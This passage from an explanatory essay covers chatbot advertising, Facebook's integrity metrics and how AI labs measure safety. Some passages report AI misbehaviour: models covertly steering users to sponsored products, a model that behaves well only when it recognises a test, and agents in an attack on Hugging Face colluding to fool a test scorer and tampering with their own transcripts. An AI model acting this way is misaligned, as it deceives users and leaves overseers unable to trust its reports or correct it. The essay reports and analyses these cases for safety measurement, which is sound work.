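Anthropic took the opposite position, promising on 4 February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and then mocking the idea of chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* quotes Altman's reply that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Claude still has no ads, but Anthropic allowed for a change of policy, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. The promise is easier to keep for a company that earns most of its money from businesses than for one with a billion users, most of whom pay nothing.

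Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described the conflict to Digiday as a "dual-alignment problem", in which a company must serve both the person asking for advice and the advertiser paying to reach them. Ads could affect that person by changing the answers, lengthening the conversation or increasing the data the company collects, and the evidence for each effect is different.

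### Could ads change the answers?

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 people, who each chose a book using a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most people didn't notice any steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

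Models also tend to comply when a company tells them to favour its sponsors over the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94% of trials. Newer models have since replaced both.

None of these experiments tested a deployed ad system. The researchers put the promotion into the chatbot's answers, whereas OpenAI says it keeps ads out of its chatbot's answers by running separate models and code. The results therefore show what could happen if OpenAI or another company dropped that separation. They are most relevant to Sponsored Agents, where a business pays for the chatbot that users talk to. Unlike the book buyers, though, people who have just clicked an ad have reason to expect a sales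 pitch.

Separate systems prevent an advertiser from buying a better mention, but they can't prevent ad revenue from influencing which version of a chatbot a company releases. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that give the same advice about back pain at work, but the second also offers to compare office chairs. If the second version leads to more conversations about shopping, it will also bring in more ad revenue. A manager who sees that result in an A/B test has a reason to release the second version.

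There is no public evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model this way. Comparing the answers that free and paying users receive wouldn't show whether it has, because both groups could be using the model that won the test. OpenAI could address the concern by promising to keep ad revenue out of the metrics it uses to choose models, and letting an outside auditor check.

### Could ads make conversations longer?

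Ads appear below answers, so each extra answer can add another place for one. If an ad earns $3 per click and 1% of people who see it click, each appearance earns 3 cents on average. A conversation with five appearances then earns 15 cents, and one with ten earns 30.

This arithmetic exaggerates the incentive. People who have already bought running shoes are unlikely to click on more shoe ads, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind each answer. Charging advertisers by click or conversion also weakens the link between chat time and revenue, because an advertiser gains nothing from a user who chats for an hour and buys nothing. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told AdExchanger that the company wants people to judge its ads by whether they help users get things done. Charging by click or conversion fits that aim better than charging by view, but it gives the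 company a new reason to steer conversations towards purchases.

Removing ads from chatbots wouldn't remove the pressure on companies to keep people attached. Ashton Anderson and colleagues argue in *Position* that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode designed and tested for long-term well-being, using measures such as whether people later regret a decision. The paper doesn't measure how much any company's targets have changed its models. Still, Replika supports the general point, since its chatbots discouraged users from leaving when they said goodbye, and it carried no ads when De Freitas and colleagues studied it.

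### More data, and less outside scrutiny

Advertising is already affecting data collection. OpenAI's system now uses conversations to choose ads and receives reports from advertisers about what people do next. This gives OpenAI a reason to connect a conversation about running with a later purchase of shoes, which it had no advertising reason to do before February 2026. Meta similarly began using chats with its AI to personalize ads in 2025.

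OpenAI says that advertisers get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see anyone's conversations. This protects against a shoe company learning about a customer's injured knee, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI itself learns. Users can, however, turn off personalization and delete their ad data.

The same protection makes the system harder to check. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI's software writes the queries used to match ads, and that advertisers can't see those queries. It also reported that OpenAI has no plans to disclose which prompts led to an ad. An advertiser therefore can't easily tell whether its ad appeared beside a request for a training plan or a message from someone in distress.

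OpenAI is developing pilot evaluations with two advertising measurement firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. Integral Ad Science plans to test the safeguards on a range of scenarios while keeping real users' conversations private. Scenarios can reveal obvious failures, such as an ad below a message about suicide, but are less likely to show how often the system misjudges the ambiguous conversations that people actually have. OpenAI could estimate that rate by giving independent reviewers a random sample of conversations in which ads appeared, with users' permission and personal details removed.

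## How product metrics shaped safety teams

Long before ChatGPT, social media companies employed large teams to limit the harm their products did. Facebook called this work "integrity". Its integrity teams had their own metrics, but the company also judged their fixes by engagement, which affected what the teams could change. AI labs faced some of the same problems once they began selling chatbots to the public.

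### Rules, classifiers and prevalence

In 2016 Facebook relied mainly on users to report posts that broke its written content rules. It then trained classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. According to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), Facebook automatically removes posts that score very high, and can send lower-scoring posts to a human reviewer or show them to fewer people. The threshold for automatic removal is high because someone describing abuse they have suffered may repeat the abuser's words.

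Facebook judges the results by prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The company takes a random sample of views and labels the content in it:

prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content / all sampled views

Facebook (2019) compared measuring the share of views that go to prohibited content to measuring pollution in the air. A post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. In 2021 Rosen, who ran integrity at Facebook, put hate speech at 0.05% of views, or 5 in every 10,000.

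Rosen also reported that Facebook had found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. As he acknowledged, that figure is much less informative than prevalence. A company that removed 100 hateful posts and missed 900 could truthfully report the same 97%, but prevalence would include every view of the 900. Outside advisers found prevalence a reasonable metric and likened it to the way police measure crime, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

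Prevalence still depends on who labels the posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed increases in nudity, violence and bullying largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the model that measures prevalence misses the same kinds of harmful posts as the model that removes them, some harmful posts will be neither removed nor counted.

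The metric also covers only what the rules forbid. A teenager who watches harmless videos until three in the morning adds nothing to it.

### Fixes that had to spare engagement

At Facebook, a model that caught bad posts had to pass the same test as one that ranked the feed. Engineers tried it on a small share of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, they discarded the model.

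*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes one such case. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and moved the worst posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved it.

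A similar dispute concerned the points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. One part of the formula boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of users. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for posts about health and civic matters, after tests showed that removing it reduced false content. Staff wanted to extend the change. According to an internal memo quoted in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

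In an undated internal plan, Facebook staff said they thought removing the boost from civic posts alone wasn't enough, because the classifier that identified those posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence. The plan proposed removing the boost from all posts in those countries, and listed meaningful social interactions (MSI) and visits among the metrics for judging the result.

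A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Facebook added in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that some of its researchers' ideas had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. That is surely true of some ideas, and a fall in engagement can be a useful warning that a classifier is hiding posts people rightly value. But engagement can also fall because the fix is working, since outrage attracts comments, and the metric doesn't show which has happened.

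Meta's Instagram app had a reminder to take a ten-minute break, but users had to turn it on. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in court in August 2026 that about two teenagers in 1,000 used such features. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the company had rejected turning the reminder on by default because it expected the change to hurt its core metrics. A tool that hardly anyone uses can't reduce engagement much or help many people.

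That week Meta agreed to settle with 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, the company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to show teenagers the reminder by default after every 15 minutes of use and to limit them to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram.

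### Facebook's Responsible AI team

One team at Facebook seemed well placed to question the role of engagement. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), published in MIT Technology Review, describes its work. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, Facebook's chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later led OpenAI's Preparedness team, to study how the company's algorithms affected society.

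The team began with five people and many ideas. One was to find comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. Members hoped the team could eventually stop projects that broke its guidelines. Former employees told Hao that this kind of work got little support because it didn't help Facebook grow.

In September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump accused technology companies of suppressing conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela to discuss AI bias. Bias became the top priority of Quiñonero Candela's team, which got more money and staff. Bias was a real problem at Facebook, and the US housing department later accused the company of choosing who saw housing ads partly by inferred race. The team built Fairness Flow, a tool that checks whether a model is equally accurate for different groups, but product teams could decide whether to use it, and Facebook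 still tied pay to engagement and growth.

"Fairness" could also be a reason to block a fix. Suppose supporters of one party post 60 false stories and supporters of another post 20. A perfect detector would flag all 80, which would be fair under the Responsible AI team's guidelines. But according to Hao, Facebook's separate policy team wanted such models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. To flag equal numbers from each side, the detector would have to ignore 40 false stories or flag 40 true ones. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team had blocked a detector of medical misinformation on these grounds, after the detector noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

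The Responsible AI team never had the job of changing recommendations to reduce misinformation or polarization, and Hao found no other team that did. A task force had studied polarization in 2017 and concluded that lowering it would also lower engagement. Most of the task force's proposals were not adopted. Another group of researchers proposed reducing the amount of gloomy material shown to users who might be depressed, and a former member said that executives hesitated over anything that reduced engagement.

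Facebook disputed much of this. It told Hao that it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", that work on misinformation was spread across many teams, and that it could find no record of the proposal about depressed users. A policy spokesperson denied any pattern of blocking fixes for political reasons. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the article was full of factual errors and wrongly assumed ill intent (The Next Web, 2021).

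Hao relied heavily on anonymous former employees. Her conclusion that Zuckerberg's desire for growth explained everything is too sweeping, because Facebook approved some fixes, including the weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts. Her narrower claim is well supported, because Facebook's own memos, which Hagey and Horwitz later published, show the same trade-off.

### How many ChatGPT users are in distress

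OpenAI was slow to look for distress among its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common such signs were. The table compares these estimates with Facebook's figure for hate speech.

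| Measure | Unit | Rate | Number per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook, 2021 | Views of content | 0.05% | 500,000 views |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | People using ChatGPT in a week | 0.07% | 700,000 people |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | People using ChatGPT in a week | 0.15% | 1.5 million people |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | People using ChatGPT in a week | 0.15% | 1.5 million people |

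The groups overlap, so adding their numbers would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 700,000 per billion users, but if they were different people each week, it would be 36 million.

Hateful posts can reach most users even when they make up a very small share of views. At Facebook's rate, someone who sees 200 posts a day would come across a hateful one every ten days on average.

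The figures also differ in that Facebook's counts the company's own failures, the harmful posts it showed to people, while OpenAI's counts users who may be unwell, many of whom may have received a good answer. OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any billion people will include many with mental illness. OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80% after an update, but didn't say how common they were before it. A 65% fall would leave 17.5% of responses unsatisfactory if the starting rate was 50%, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

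Rare conditions are hard to count because small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. Suppose software flags 0.07% of users. If it catches 90% of real cases but also wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy people, the true rate is about 0.02%, or 220,000 people per billion. If it never flags a healthy person but misses half of the real cases, the true rate is 0.14%, or 1.4 million per billion. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. Even the clinicians it hired to judge ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

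### Violation rates and the malicious user

Before a release, labs can't measure what happens in real conversations, so they test models with prepared prompts. The violation rate is the share of these prompts to which a model gives an answer the lab's rules forbid. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so labs also measure how often it refuses harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Platforms face the same trade-off. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one action in 11 was a mistake.

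OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares answers from the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, as graded by another language model. The violation rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on prompts involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 49.3% to 2.4% on prompts about emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests from cases its models handled badly, so the August figures greatly overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

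OpenAI created both tests for the October update, after the August model had launched without them. For the August model, as for the GPT-4o update that April, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI said it used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

This focus was practical because a request for a bomb recipe is easy to recognize and one bad answer is enough to show a failure, whereas flattery can do harm over hundreds of messages, none of which would break a content rule. Still, OpenAI's staff had known about the danger to ordinary users since at least 2020, when they argued about people's dependence on Replika. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

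### What came from platforms and what didn't

The best-documented transfer is in writing and enforcing content rules. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's early rules on what people could post, then became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in 2022. Because he did nearly the same job at both companies, his move is stronger evidence of this transfer than the moves of hundreds of other former Meta employees whose work at OpenAI is unknown.

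Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution", a written list of principles. The training method came from the company's own safety research, but some of the principles came from the rules of consumer platforms. In 2023 Anthropic said the constitution's sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, trust and safety practice, and Apple's terms of service.

The link to platforms is less certain for prevalence. OpenAI uses the word but doesn't credit platforms for it, and doctors used it long before either industry existed. OpenAI counts the share of people with a condition, which is closer to the medical meaning than to Facebook's, and it compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease. Without records of who designed the estimates, independent development is at least as plausible as borrowing from platforms.

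When OpenAI gave ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs, it noted that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. Facebook's engineers had to show something similar about their fixes. But any company would want to know whether a safeguard makes its product worse, and OpenAI didn't say that a drop in preference would have stopped the launch.

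Other safety methods have clearly different origins:

| Method | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with a biological weapon or cyberattack, or copy itself | Research on catastrophic risk, biosecurity and computer security |
| Interpretability | Studies the calculations inside a model | Academic and industrial research on neural networks, especially for images |
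| Tests for deception | Give a model a reason and an opportunity to lie | AI safety researchers' concern that a model might hide its aims |

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before Quiñonero Candela joined. This makes it less likely that Facebook's methods shaped OpenAI's capability tests through him.

### Where averages fail

An average rate works well for harms that are frequent, visible and limited. If views of hate speech fall from 10 in 10,000 to 5, people see half as much of it, and the company can check this with another sample.

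Measuring safety by how often a model fails works badly when a single failure could be a disaster. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean a million failures over a billion conversations. A million rude answers would be embarrassing, but one usable set of instructions for a deadly virus could be far worse. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore test whether experts using their best methods can get the model to do something dangerous at all, rather than measuring how often it does so in normal use.

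Averages also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 95 of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of situations it doesn't recognize as tests. Testers would record a failure rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. People who post hate speech also try to evade detection, but Facebook can sample views of their posts without their cooperation.

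In 2026 the evaluation organization METR investigated an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer reports that the agents had worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test, and that some had found ways to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. An average calculated from those scores or transcripts would be unreliable however many agents it covered.

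### What can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model that could substantially help with a biological or cyber attack needs adequate safeguards before release. Since the GPT-4o episode, problems with a model's behaviour can also block a launch under the company's published rules. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It has since described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where its safeguards had been weakest.

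None of the documents on ChatGPT's behaviour includes a minimum score that a model must reach before OpenAI can release it. The company can therefore run all the tests it promised, get a poor result on emotional reliance and still decide that the model is good enough to release.

Laws have begun to require some measurements. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking.

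The number of referrals is easy to count but hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, the software has become better at detecting distress, or the app has more users. An earlier draft of the law would also have made companies report how often their chatbots themselves brought up suicide, a more direct measure of the product's behaviour.

California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, deals with rare disasters differently. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report each critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.
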